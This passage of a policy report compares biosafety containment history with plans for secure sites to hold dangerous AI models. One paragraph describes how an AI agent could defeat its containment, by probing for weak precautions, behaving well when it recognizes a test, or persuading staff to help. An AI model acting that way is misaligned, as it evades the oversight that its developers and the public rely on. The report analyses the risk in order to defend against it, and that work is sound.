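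Breakdowns lengthen the queue further. A closure as long as AISI's nine-week halt would delay four two-week evaluations. If the site is normally in use 80% of the time, the backlog would take months to clear after the repairs.

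## What happened when biosafety laboratories and hospitals ran short of containment?

In three American emergencies between 2014 and 2021, other things usually ran short before buildings did. Hospitals had isolation beds they couldn't staff, public laboratories waited for a test kit that worked, and a factory held in reserve for pandemics spoiled enough vaccine for hundreds of millions of doses. People have run high-containment laboratories and isolation wards for decades, and their mistakes are a useful guide for secure AI facilities, although some of the lessons don't apply.

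### Four levels of laboratory

Biologists match their precautions to the danger of the work, using four biosafety levels (BSLs). Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that don't make healthy people ill | Hand washing and a door that closes; work on open benches |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards, such as seasonal influenza | Trained staff, restricted access, cabinets for work that might splash or spray |
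| BSL-3 | Serious diseases that people catch by breathing, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, filtered air that flows inward, medical checks on staff |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal diseases, usually without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed glove cabinets; chemical showers; decontamination of all waste |

WGBH (2018) described Boston University's BSL-4 laboratory shortly before work with Ebola began there. Researchers put on suits, pass an iris scan and enter a chemical shower room, where the far door opens only after the near one has sealed. Cameras cover the laboratory, and nobody may work alone. People easily become dehydrated after four hours in a suit.

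*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the right level of containment depends on what laboratory staff will do with a pathogen as well as on its danger rating. Growing a virus in large volumes, or turning it into a fine spray, calls for more protection than handling a small sample. Similarly, an AI model that only answers written questions needs less containment than the same model with hacking tools and no safeguards.

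Some laboratories also fall between the official biosafety levels. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* located 57 that call themselves "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions. No international guidance defines the term, and little or no research shows that the extra precautions are enough for the riskier experiments these laboratories do.

### How many BSL-4 laboratories are there?

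At the start of 2023, King's College London counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, three under construction and 15 planned, in 27 countries.

| Region | Operating | Under construction or planned | Where the new ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 | United Kingdom, Spain |
| North America | 12 | 3 | United States, Canada |
| Asia | 9 | 11 | India (4), and others in China, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Taiwan |
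| Oceania | 4 | 0 | None; all four existing ones are in Australia |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | Côte d'Ivoire |
| South America | 0 | 1 | Brazil |

Other counts differ widely. Garbuglia and colleagues cite Muluneh and others (2025), who found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, including 17 in the United States. They also cite a World Health Organization figure of 43. No international registry exists, countries define maximum containment differently, and some counts include laboratories that haven't been built yet. Most BSL-4 laboratories belong to public health bodies and are in cities, so they should be much easier to find than an isolated room inside an AI company's data center. Since experts still disagree about how many of these laboratories exist, a reliable inventory of secure AI sites will probably need compulsory reporting.

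The number of laboratories is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. Of the 46 whose floor area King's College London could establish, 22 were under 200 square meters, about the size of a singles tennis court, and only nine were over 1,000. Only 15 could work with infected animals, which scientists often need to test a treatment.

### Boston and Kansas

Two American laboratories show how long it can take to get from a decision to a working site.

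| | Boston | Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| First commitment | Federal award of $128 million, September 2003 | Presidential directive, 2004 |
| Construction of the laboratory | 2006–2008 | 2015–2022 |
| Cost | About $200 million | $1.25 billion |
| Work at lower levels | BSL-2 approval in March 2012 | BSL-1 from June 2023, BSL-2 from February 2024 |
| BSL-4 approval | December 2017 | No date set as of July 2026 |
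| First use at BSL-4 | Ebola samples arrive in August 2018 | None |

Boston's laboratory was funded and built fairly quickly, but approval to study Ebola there took years longer. Boston University's *Biosafety lab gets go-ahead* dates the controversy over the site, in a crowded neighborhood, to the federal award. Opponents sued in state and federal court, and BU Quad's *BU BioLab Triggers Community Concern* (2011) found the laboratory still closed three years after construction ended. When the largest Ebola epidemic in history struck West Africa in 2014, the laboratory was finished and designed for such viruses, but nobody could legally study them there. WGBH interviewed a virologist who had moved from Germany expecting to start BSL-4 work on Ebola soon and was still waiting nine years later. The city's health commission gave final approval in December 2017, according to BU Today's *NEIDL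 BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017), and the first Ebola samples arrived eight months later, according to When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*. The whole process took almost 15 years.

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas is supposed to be the first American laboratory able to hold cattle and other large animals at BSL-4. Fortune (2023) reported that the first cost estimate was $451 million, and that the director expected approval for work on dangerous pathogens by late 2024. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility’s Design* (2026) found that in July 2026 the site was still working only at BSL-1 and BSL-2. The USDA then expected registration for BSL-3 work in spring 2027. It had no timeline for BSL-4 but promised one by the end of September.

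Another department, Homeland Security, built the site and was responsible for commissioning it, which means testing every system and documenting that it works. The departments' agreement did not specify whether the results had to satisfy the federal program that licenses work on dangerous pathogens. An outside review in 2023 found no major fault in the design or construction. But it listed five items as failures, 117 as inconclusive and 57 as missing, and USDA could not apply for registration with those records. By September 2025, a contractor had listed 59 kinds of problem to fix before BSL-3 commissioning, many of them in hundreds of places. Sixteen, including faults in room seals and air pressure, were serious enough to make the site fail its inspection.

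The inspector general put the cost to USDA at $78.4 million as of April 2026. USDA spent $35.3 million of this running high-level laboratories that could not do their intended research. In 2025 it had also stopped research, though not diagnostic work, at Plum Island, the site that the Kansas facility is replacing, so the country lost some of its capacity before the replacement was ready.

The missing records are the most relevant problem for AI. In Kansas the builder finished the walls and air systems without producing evidence the regulator would accept. A company or agency could easily do the same with a secure data center, especially since nobody has yet settled what evidence the operator of an SL5 site must provide, or to whom.

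### Nobody worked out how many were needed

The United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990 and added three by 2000. By 2007, after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, ten more had opened, were under construction or were planned. *Oversight Without Obstruction* cites these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

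In 2009 GAO recommended making one body responsible for determining how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, how many it had, and their combined risk, and it repeated the point in 2013. A year later it concluded that the laboratories' expansion had followed individual agencies' missions and budgets, without a government-wide strategy, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO later reported that the government still had not assigned anyone this responsibility. So the country tripled its number of BSL-4 laboratories, including planned ones, without estimating how many it needed.

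In *High-Containment Laboratories*, testimony given the same year as the recommendation, GAO said it wanted the number of laboratories to be "no greater or less than necessary", because accidents happen, mainly through human error or failures of management and equipment. To take an invented figure, suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious escape each year. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 5% with five laboratories and 14% with 15. A new laboratory may well be safer than an old one, and it may help researchers find a treatment that saves more people than its accidents kill. Someone would have to look at all the laboratories together to weigh these effects, but each agency had reason to look only at its own.

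Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 infections and escapes from laboratories between 2000 and 2021. Staff mistakes in following procedures accounted for 69% of them. Infections happened even under high containment, as when a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory in 2003. In one of the largest accidents, a plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and bacteria drifted into the surrounding area. The city had recorded more than 10,000 cases of brucellosis by the end of November 2020. The true number of laboratory accidents is probably higher than any published count, because some places do not require reporting.

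### Ebola and the ten-bed unit, 2014

When the Ebola epidemic began, four American hospitals had biocontainment units, wards built for patients with the most dangerous infections. The units were at Emory University in Atlanta, the University of Nebraska in Omaha, the National Institutes of Health near Washington, and a hospital in Montana that served a nearby BSL-4 laboratory. Together they could take fewer than a dozen Ebola patients at once. Nebraska's unit had ten beds, but its staff expected to manage only two or three Ebola patients at a time because each needed so much nursing and produced so much contaminated waste.

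Waste disposal also held up Emory's unit. Its waste contractor at first refused to collect anything that had been near an Ebola patient, and one patient could fill 40 bags a day. The unit had practiced for 12 years before its first Ebola case, but the contractor had not agreed to the plan.

American hospitals never ran out of beds for Ebola patients in 2014 and 2015. They treated 11 people, spread over several months, and nine survived. The worst failure happened at a Dallas hospital that was not supposed to receive such patients. In September 2014, Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia, went to its emergency department with a fever. Staff sent him home. He returned by ambulance three days later and died on October 8. Two of his nurses caught Ebola and recovered after moving to specialized units, where no staff member caught the disease. The Dallas hospital had isolation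 rooms and protective clothing, but its staff had little practice using them for Ebola.

The government then built a tiered network of hospitals. Ordinary hospitals would recognize and isolate suspected cases, assessment hospitals would care for patients until test results came back, and more than 50 treatment centers would take confirmed cases. The next tier was ten regional centers, one for each federal health region. Each had to accept a patient within eight hours, be able to treat two Ebola patients at once, have isolation rooms for ten people with airborne infections, and hold regular exercises. Emory, Nebraska and Bellevue Hospital in New York ran a national center to train and assess the others. The network later grew to 13 regional centers, which guarantees room for at least 26 Ebola patients.

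That network suits a rare disease with only a few patients at a time. Some of its hospitals treated early American COVID-19 patients, including people evacuated from a cruise ship, but within weeks there were so many patients that extra beds in specialized units would have made almost no difference. AI planners face a similar choice of scale. A few excellent sites could hold one or two dangerous models, but they wouldn't help much if many companies had such models.

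### One faulty kit in a hundred laboratories, 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) founded the Laboratory Response Network in 1999 with the FBI and the association of state public health laboratories. The network was meant for situations like the one in January 2020, when the country needed a test for an unfamiliar disease. Its members had trained staff, equipment, and agreed procedures for such testing. CDC was supposed to design a test and send out kits, which laboratories across the country would start using within days.

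The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized CDC's coronavirus test on February 4, and kits went out to about 100 public health laboratories that week. Each laboratory had to check its kit before using it, and many got positive results from samples that contained no virus. In a later review, CDC found that one component was contaminated and that another was badly designed and could react with itself, giving a false signal.

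On February 26 the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the troublesome component. For the three weeks before that, most of them had to send their samples to CDC in Atlanta. By February 26 the United States had tested fewer than 500 people, apart from evacuees, while South Korea had tested tens of thousands. Many university and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency rules required FDA authorization first, a requirement the FDA relaxed on February 29. Laboratories then ran short of swabs, chemicals for extracting the virus's genetic material, and other basic supplies.

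In February 2020, about 100 laboratories were relying on one supplier's test kit, so one set of faults stopped most of them from testing at the same time. A second, already authorized test design from another supplier would have helped more than another 100 laboratories using the same kit. Secure AI sites that share one package of sandbox software could also fail together, as several testbeds with similar weaknesses did in the summer of 2026.

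### The factories that were supposed to be ready

In 2012 the US Department of Health and Human Services chose three centers, in Maryland, Texas and North Carolina, to make vaccines in an emergency. The first contracts were worth about $400 million. The goal was 50 million doses within four months of a new influenza pandemic.

The Maryland center was a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which had little experience with large-scale production there. In 2020 the government ordered $628 million of work from the company, mostly to reserve and expand its capacity, and Emergent began making the active ingredients for two COVID-19 vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's. Both vaccines used modified viruses, and the factory made them at the same time. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

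FDA inspectors visited in April and found poorly trained workers, dirty surfaces, and staff and waste moving through the building in ways that could spread contamination. Production stopped for more than three months. Congressional investigators later estimated that the factory's failures led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine ingredient. The government ended the contract in November 2021. Other manufacturers made up much of the shortfall in the United States, so the lost doses probably mattered more to countries waiting for exports.

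The Texas center didn't deliver much either. The government reserved space there for Novavax's vaccine, but the first Novavax doses Americans received, in 2022, came from a factory in India. The North Carolina factory was in better shape because its owner used it every year to make seasonal influenza vaccine, which gave it regular customers, an experienced workforce and frequent inspections. But it was built for influenza and played little part in making COVID-19 vaccines.

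These factories suggest that a secure AI site left idle until an emergency may fail when its staff first try to use it. But a busy site could take months to make room for a dangerous model. It would be better to give the site ordinary work that resembles the emergency and that staff can drop at short notice. Routine evaluations of less dangerous models seem suitable, provided their developers accept interruptions.

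### Staff, supplies, space and systems

Hospital emergency planners divide surge capacity into staff, supplies, space and systems. Systems are everything that makes the other three work together, such as transfer agreements, communications, waste collection and clear authority to act.

| Part | In a hospital or laboratory | In a secure AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Nurses and technicians trained for high containment | Vetted operators, security engineers, evaluators |
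| Supplies | Protective suits, swabs, working test kits | Accelerators, tested software, test materials, spare parts |
| Space | Isolation rooms, BSL-4 laboratories | Guarded rooms with power and cooling |
| Systems | Transfer agreements, waste contracts, licenses | Contracts for moving weights, control of encryption keys, rules for stopping a test |

The scarcest resource limits capacity. If a hospital has ten isolation rooms, suits for eight patients, nurses for three and a waste contract that covers two, it can take only two patients, even if it builds ten more rooms.

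Staff run short so often because high containment is very labor-intensive. Suppose an Ebola patient needs two nurses in the room at all times, and each nurse can safely spend four hours in a suit. That makes 12 nurse-shifts a day, or 84 a week. If each nurse works four shifts a week, one patient needs 21 nurses, and ten patients need 210. A hospital can borrow nurses from other wards, but they have to learn how to take off a contaminated suit without touching the outside, preferably before an emergency.

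Secure AI sites would have a smaller version of the same problem. Under the SL5 draft's two-person rule, a room that runs day and night would need at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, not counting those who study the model. All nine would need background checks, and rushing the checks would weaken one of the site's main protections.

Hospital planners also distinguish three stages of a surge. In the conventional stage, a hospital uses its normal rooms and methods. In the contingency stage, it adapts with little loss of quality, for example by treating intensive-care patients in a recovery room. In the crisis stage, it knowingly gives worse care because the alternative is no care. AI developers could describe their fallback plans in the same way, though they rarely do. A purpose-built site would be the conventional stage, and a rented enclave for a finished model would be a contingency.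 Unplugging an ordinary cluster from the internet and posting guards at the door would be a crisis measure. All three can be useful, as long as nobody treats the crisis measure as equivalent to a purpose-built site.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies have borrowed the form of biosafety levels. In 2023 Anthropic said it had loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels, which include ASL-3, on them. The two systems mostly share the idea that greater danger requires stricter precautions. US health agencies publish the guidelines for biosafety levels, and a laboratory must pass a federal inspection before working with the most dangerous pathogens. Anthropic writes its own levels, decides when a model reaches one, and has narrowed ASL-3 since introducing it. In that respect, ASL-3 is closer to the self-described "BSL-3+" laboratories than to BSL-4.

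The two kinds of level also address different threats. Biosafety is mainly about preventing accidents, while biosecurity, a separate field, covers theft and deliberate misuse. Governments have been slower to regulate biosecurity. Of the 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories built or planned, King's College London gave 21 a high score for biosafety rules but only 12 for biosecurity. RAND's security levels for model weights belong with biosecurity, since they are defined by the type of attacker they are meant to stop. A secure AI site needs protection against accidents as well as theft and misuse.

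The long lead times of biosafety laboratories are most relevant to new AI buildings at the highest security level. The Boston laboratory took almost 15 years, and the Kansas laboratory still has no date for BSL-4 work more than 22 years after the directive. Lawsuits and an unclear handover caused much of the delay, so an AI site need not take as long. But the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 depends on approval, staffing and testing going far more smoothly than they did at either laboratory. At an existing site, OpenAI and Los Alamos needed only about seven months to put a model on a classified computer, because the building, guards and cleared staff were already there.

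GAO's argument about accidents applies to AI with little change, because each site that holds a dangerous model's weights adds a place they could be stolen from and a group of people who can make mistakes. The AI incidents of July 2026 also had causes similar to those of laboratory accidents, since staff had mostly failed to apply precautions they already knew about. These risks favor a few well-run sites over many mediocre ones, but a single site would leave no backup when it closed for repairs.

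### Where the comparison breaks down

Pathogens also copy themselves, but anyone who steals a virus has to keep it alive, transport it and know how to grow it. A thief can send a model's weights across the world in minutes or hours, and the copy works exactly like the original on suitable chips. Public health workers can end an outbreak by finding and isolating everyone who is infected, as they did after laboratory workers caught SARS in 2003 and 2004. Nobody can find and isolate every copy of leaked weights, so a leak is harder to reverse than most laboratory escapes, even if it kills nobody.

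Defenders also benefit from being able to store and copy a model. They can encrypt it and leave it switched off for a month without it changing, which a hospital can't do with a patient. They can pause a test to free up chips, or study identical copies at two sites and compare the results. So an AI emergency may put less pressure on space than a medical one, at least while the developer still controls every copy.

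It is also much easier to turn an ordinary AI cluster into a secure site than to turn an office into a laboratory. The cluster already has the accelerators a secure site would use, and engineers can disconnect it from the internet in a day, which would stop most remote attacks and limit where an agent could go. An office can't become a BSL-4 laboratory in a week, because its walls leak and its air flows the wrong way. Converted clusters could therefore supply a good deal of emergency capacity against criminals and escaping agents, but very little against a state that can bribe staff or tamper with hardware.

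The last and most serious difference is that an AI agent can try to defeat its containment. A virus can't, so laboratories can measure how often their precautions fail and expect roughly the same rate next year. In experiments with fluorescent tracers, for example, workers made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps when transferring liquids, depending on their experience. An AI agent can search for the weakest precaution, try again after a failure and pass what it learns to other agents. It may also behave well when it recognizes a test, or persuade a member of staff to help it. The failure rate therefore depends on the model, and a site's record of safely holding earlier models is only limited evidence that it can hold a more capable one.

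## How could capacity be made ready in advance?

Governments and developers have five main ways to prepare for a dangerous model. They can build a small reserve site for running finished models, or design ordinary data centers that their owners can upgrade later. They can agree in advance to open government sites to developers, or share one facility among several companies or countries. They can also train teams that take a test environment to wherever the model is. The quickest options protect the weights least, and those that protect them best take years, so a sensible plan would combine several.

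The costs and times in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | Time to readiness | Assurance reached | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve site for inference | $7–62 million for chips, plus a secure building | 1–3 years | Possibly SL5, though nobody has demonstrated it | A government, or a contractor working for one |
| Upgradeable data center | A modest addition to the building cost, and much more on upgrading | About 2 years to build, then at least 6 months to upgrade | Ordinary at first, then SL4 or SL5 if the upgrade works | The developer or its landlord |
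| Government site by prior agreement | Low, apart from the work it displaces | About 7 months the first time, perhaps weeks after that | Fit for classified work | The host agency |
| Shared facility | From hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars | 3 years or more | Possibly SL5, with more people to vet | A joint board on paper, the host country in a crisis |
| Portable test environment and team | Several million dollars a year | 2–6 months | Good against an agent; against thieves, only as good as the host building | The team runs the tests, and the developer keeps the weights |

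### A small reserve site

Nevo proposes three steps toward SL5. First, CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would study which existing sites they could convert, and what construction, legal powers and management a new one would need. Defense or Energy would then pay for small pilot sites that run models but do not do the main part of their training. Engineers would test security components there, and staff would learn the work. Government clients could use the pilots for sensitive jobs, and the pilots would double as emergency sites. Full SL5 facilities would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

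The order is sensible because the second step would provide some emergency capacity even if Congress never paid for the third. Nevo gives no price for the pilots, but the chips would be fairly cheap. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100 accelerator. At a deliberately high $100,000 each for newer chips, a 72-chip rack would cost $7.2 million, and the 620 chips needed to test a model with teams of 50 agents would cost $62 million. Spread over four years, the chips would cost between $1.8 million and $15.5 million a year. The nine people needed to keep two on duty around the clock would cost about $3 million a year, more than the chips at the smallest site.

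One objection to keeping chips idle is that they lose value quickly and switching them off saves very little. By IFP's figures, an H100 loses about $11,250 in value a year, while its electricity costs about 5% of that. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so leaving one empty for a year would forgo about $2.4 billion.

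The objection is decisive at that scale, but a reserve can be much smaller. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses about 200 megawatts for an estimated 100,000 chips. At that ratio, 620 chips need about 1.2 megawatts, and leaving them idle would forgo about $30 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure roughly every seven hours last summer. Routine evaluations could recover part of the cost, if the site kept enough time free for emergencies. The owner would still have to replace the chips every few years, because old ones may not run the newest models well.

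Nevo also suggests stockpiling critical AI components, much as the United States stores oil. Unlike oil, accelerators do not keep for decades, so a stockpile makes more sense for equipment that ages slowly, such as data diodes, shielding and power supplies.

A reserve could also encourage riskier development. A company that expects a government site to take in its dangerous model may train the model sooner or spend less on its own security. To discourage this, the government could charge for the site, admit only developers who already meet a security baseline, and keep the site too small to serve customers, so a company would still lose money whenever it had to move a product there.

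This is only a partial answer, since a government in a real emergency would probably admit a careless company anyway. There is no good evidence on how developers would respond to having a reserve. But they trained increasingly capable models in 2026 without one, so leaving it unbuilt doesn't seem to make them cautious.

### Data centers that owners can upgrade later

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. For example, a builder could leave room around the racks for shielding and route the cables through a few points where engineers could later limit outgoing data. Making these changes at a working site might mean closing it and moving walls.

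The institute consulted 21 experts and makes four recommendations:

- Governments should develop a security standard for AI data centers in stages, beginning with the best current practice and ending with protection against states.
- They should fund research on signal leaks, tampered hardware and weight theft. In the United States, this could include two new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.
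- AI companies and governments should share information about security incidents and near misses. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.
- Governments should find out which important components come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted places.

A standard would help with all five options, because governments could write it into contracts and insurers could ask about it. But a company would not delay a profitable data center to meet it, because even a cheap security feature becomes expensive if it holds up the opening. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million over its life, and a one-year delay about $550 million.

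IFP's proposal for special compute zones is meant to reverse that incentive. The government would choose areas where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It would speed up permits and help finance new power plants, and in return the companies would commit to protecting their technology from foreign states. If a zone saved the owner of a 100-megawatt site a year, and the extra security work took three months, the owner would be about $370 million ahead before paying for the security. This is a good bargain for both sides, but the government would have to inspect the security before connecting the power, because it would be reluctant to shut down a data center worth billions of dollars over a missing safeguard.

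Secure sites also slow research. Nevo replies that the country should develop "optionality", the ability to raise security quickly, without necessarily using every tool at once. This avoids the slowdown until a developer switches to SL5. Its researchers will then work more slowly, so a company in a close race may keep postponing the switch. The option is valuable only if somebody has decided beforehand what would trigger the switch.

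### Government sites by prior agreement

Opening a classified site to developers is probably the fastest way to get strong protection against theft. OpenAI and Los Alamos needed seven months to install o3. An agreement made in advance could save much of that time in an emergency if it specified whose work could be displaced, which of the developer's staff could enter, who would hold the encryption keys, and when the weights would be removed.

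More such sites may become available. In June, NNSA (2026), the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, announced a classified cloud system it had set up with Amazon Web Services. The system is approved for secret information, including nuclear weapons data. It is unclear whether it has enough accelerators for a frontier model or could accept one from another company.

Some guarded sites also have good access to power. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) rated 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired plants. Most had moderate potential. Two of the three best were Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which already have strict security because both do nuclear weapons work.

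The most serious objection to this option is that state custody concentrates power. An agency that holds a dangerous model could use it for spying or attacks, and classification would make this hard to discover. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare describes the two presidential directives of June 2026 as a more "custodial" approach to AI. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that one of them only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

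An agreement could limit the danger by splitting the encryption key, so that neither the agency nor the developer could start the model alone. It could also set an end date and give a court or a congressional committee access to the logs. The government could publish how many models it holds without naming them. Leaving the model with its developer would also concentrate power, in a company that voters can't remove.

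These protections are useful but incomplete. Once the model is running in a government building, government guards control who enters, and a determined administration could ignore the agreement. Safeguards can make misuse slower and easier to prove afterward, but no contract or hardware can guarantee that the host will obey the law.

### A facility shared by several owners

Several developers could share the cost of one excellent site, and countries without their own could buy access to it. Many would need to, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union had less than 5%. They want democracies to cooperate on building data centers, researching safety and reporting incidents. A shared emergency site would fit that plan.

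Rivals would have to trust the operator with their weights. Separate rooms, separate keys and an operator that makes no models of its own would help, and so would a rule about who goes first when two models arrive at the same time. Negotiating these arrangements takes time. The EU's plan for shared AI "gigafactories" is a discouraging example, since construction still hadn't begun more than a year after the plan was announced.

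The host country would also have more power than the other members. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law may let a government force a company to disclose data or change its operations. A host could also use the site as leverage in a dispute, and the other members would worry about this most during the kind of crisis the site was built for.

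Capacity concentrated at one site could also be lost in a single attack. Brookings describes how Iranian drone strikes on March 1, 2026 damaged the structures of three AWS data centers in the Middle East and interrupted their power. Water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said Iran's forces had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. According to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the price of war insurance in the Gulf then rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

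An attack on a secure site could stop the work, and blast damage might open the shielded walls. Firefighters would also have to come in past the guards. Owners can reinforce a building, put it underground, jam drones or install air defenses, but Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones or protect the site's power supply.

The best protection against losing a site is a second one far away, left empty until the first fails. Three sites in one region did not give AWS much protection, because one enemy could reach all of them. If each of two distant sites had an independent 5% chance of being out of action when an emergency starts, both would be out in only one emergency in 400. The empty site holds no weights to steal, so it adds little risk of theft, but someone has to keep an encrypted copy of the model elsewhere in case the first site is destroyed.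 This approach works well for small inference sites but badly for training sites, because nobody will build a spare that costs tens of billions of dollars.

### Test environments and teams that travel

A portable test environment would contain sandboxes, cyber ranges, monitoring tools and a store of approved software, ready to install on an isolated cluster. A trained team would bring it to the developer, whose accelerators would run the model. A team of 12 would cost about $4 million a year if each member cost as much as a technical employee at CAISI. AISI needed about nine weeks to rebuild its testbed after the July incident, and a team with a portable environment already built could avoid much of that delay.

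The kit would control what an agent could reach, but the developer's building and staff would still protect the weights. The developer could also interfere with the tests or read the questions, unless the team used a secure enclave. The teams should have at least two kits of different design, so that one flaw could not defeat them all.

None of the five options could contain an open-weight model after release, and there is no good response to a dangerous model that is already public. Thiergart set open weights aside in the 2025 talk as "a whole other situation". The reserve would be as useful for open-weight models as for any others if developers submitted them for testing before release. But the US testing program excludes them, and the government has little influence over foreign developers. The reserve is still worth having for models whose developers keep the weights private, though it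 will cover fewer dangers if open-weight models catch up with them.

### What an emergency can't speed up

The table starts with the quickest step and ends with the slowest. Some of the steps can happen at the same time.

| Time from the decision | Step | Could an emergency shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| About a day | Disconnect an ordinary cluster and post guards | It is already fast |
| 9 weeks | Rebuild a testbed for agents, as AISI did | Yes, with a kit prepared beforehand |
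| 6 months, as a target | Upgrade a prepared data center to SL5 | Unknown, because nobody has tried |
| 7 months | Put a model on an existing classified computer, as at Los Alamos | Yes, with an agreement and tested equipment |
| Often many months | Vet new staff | Only by checking them less thoroughly |
| 13–42 months | Build and power a large data center | Partly, with faster permits or power generated on site |
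| Possibly years | Show that a new site meets a security standard | Only by accepting weaker evidence |
| Years | Add security features to a new generation of chips | No |
| About 10 years | Build a new transmission line | No |

The construction figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who measured the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. A major data center takes about 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The 147-megawatt first phase at Abilene took 13 months. These figures exclude early planning and land permits. Colt began operating a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

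Many of the longest delays come from getting power. IFP reports that a new American transmission line takes 10 years on average. Companies can avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, but in 2025 the largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Even with emergency powers, a president could do little more than redirect turbines from other buyers.

A small reserve site avoids most of this. It would need less than 1% of the power of Abilene's first phase, which an existing government campus or data center could probably supply. Vetting, proof of security and better chips are the parts of its schedule that can't be rushed. Vetting can start before the building is finished, but testing the complete site has to wait until the equipment is in place. A government that wants a site by 2029 should therefore recruit staff and settle the standard of proof before it chooses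 a location. Until better chips arrive, the site would have to rely more on its walls, guards and supply chain.

### What had begun by December 2026

Governments had made the most progress on standards and on land for large data centers. The parts of these plans that would create an emergency site were still mostly proposals.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Nevo's feasibility study and pilot sites | No public sign that an agency has started either; RAND has published a suitable design |
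| A security standard for AI data centers | Drafts under way |
| Sharing of information about incidents | Partly begun |
| Special compute zones | Federal land and power are becoming available; security terms are unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee since July 23 |
| Testing program at the Energy Department | Introduced in Congress; apparently not law |
| Critical infrastructure status for AI data centers | Proposed |

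**Standards.** Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST is a first step toward the standard IAPS wanted. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft and on RAND's work on SL3. An SL3 standard would be useful much sooner, because more companies could meet it. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that June's executive order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which might carry some of the incident warnings IAPS had in mind.

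**Land and power.** Digital Journal's *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (2026) describes a project at a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio that could grow to 8 gigawatts. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports similar plans for a site in Kentucky. These projects resemble the government's half of IFP's bargain. It is unclear whether the companies have promised the other half, which is security that could withstand an attack by a state. The Department of Energy expects the Kentucky project to create 600 permanent jobs (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026), and many of those workers would need vetting if the site held a dangerous model.

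The presidential memorandum of June 5 comes closest to ordering reserve capacity. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum is meant to give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced AI, from several suppliers. It also calls for high-security computing facilities for future systems and a reserve of outside experts. Developers could use these facilities in an emergency if the owners planned for it, but there is no public sign of a site, a budget or a right for developers to use them.

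**Congress** has moved more slowly. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would give the federal government oversight of how companies develop and release frontier models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment rules after the Hugging Face incident and have the committee take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

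An earlier bill would go further by creating a compulsory testing program at the Energy Department and fining companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also have to develop containment protocols. Of the measures before Congress, this one would do the most to connect the power to test a model with an agency that already runs secure sites.

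Other proposals are at an earlier stage. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends making AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for digital and physical security and enough spare sites to avoid single points of failure. These standards would raise ordinary security, though probably not to SL5.

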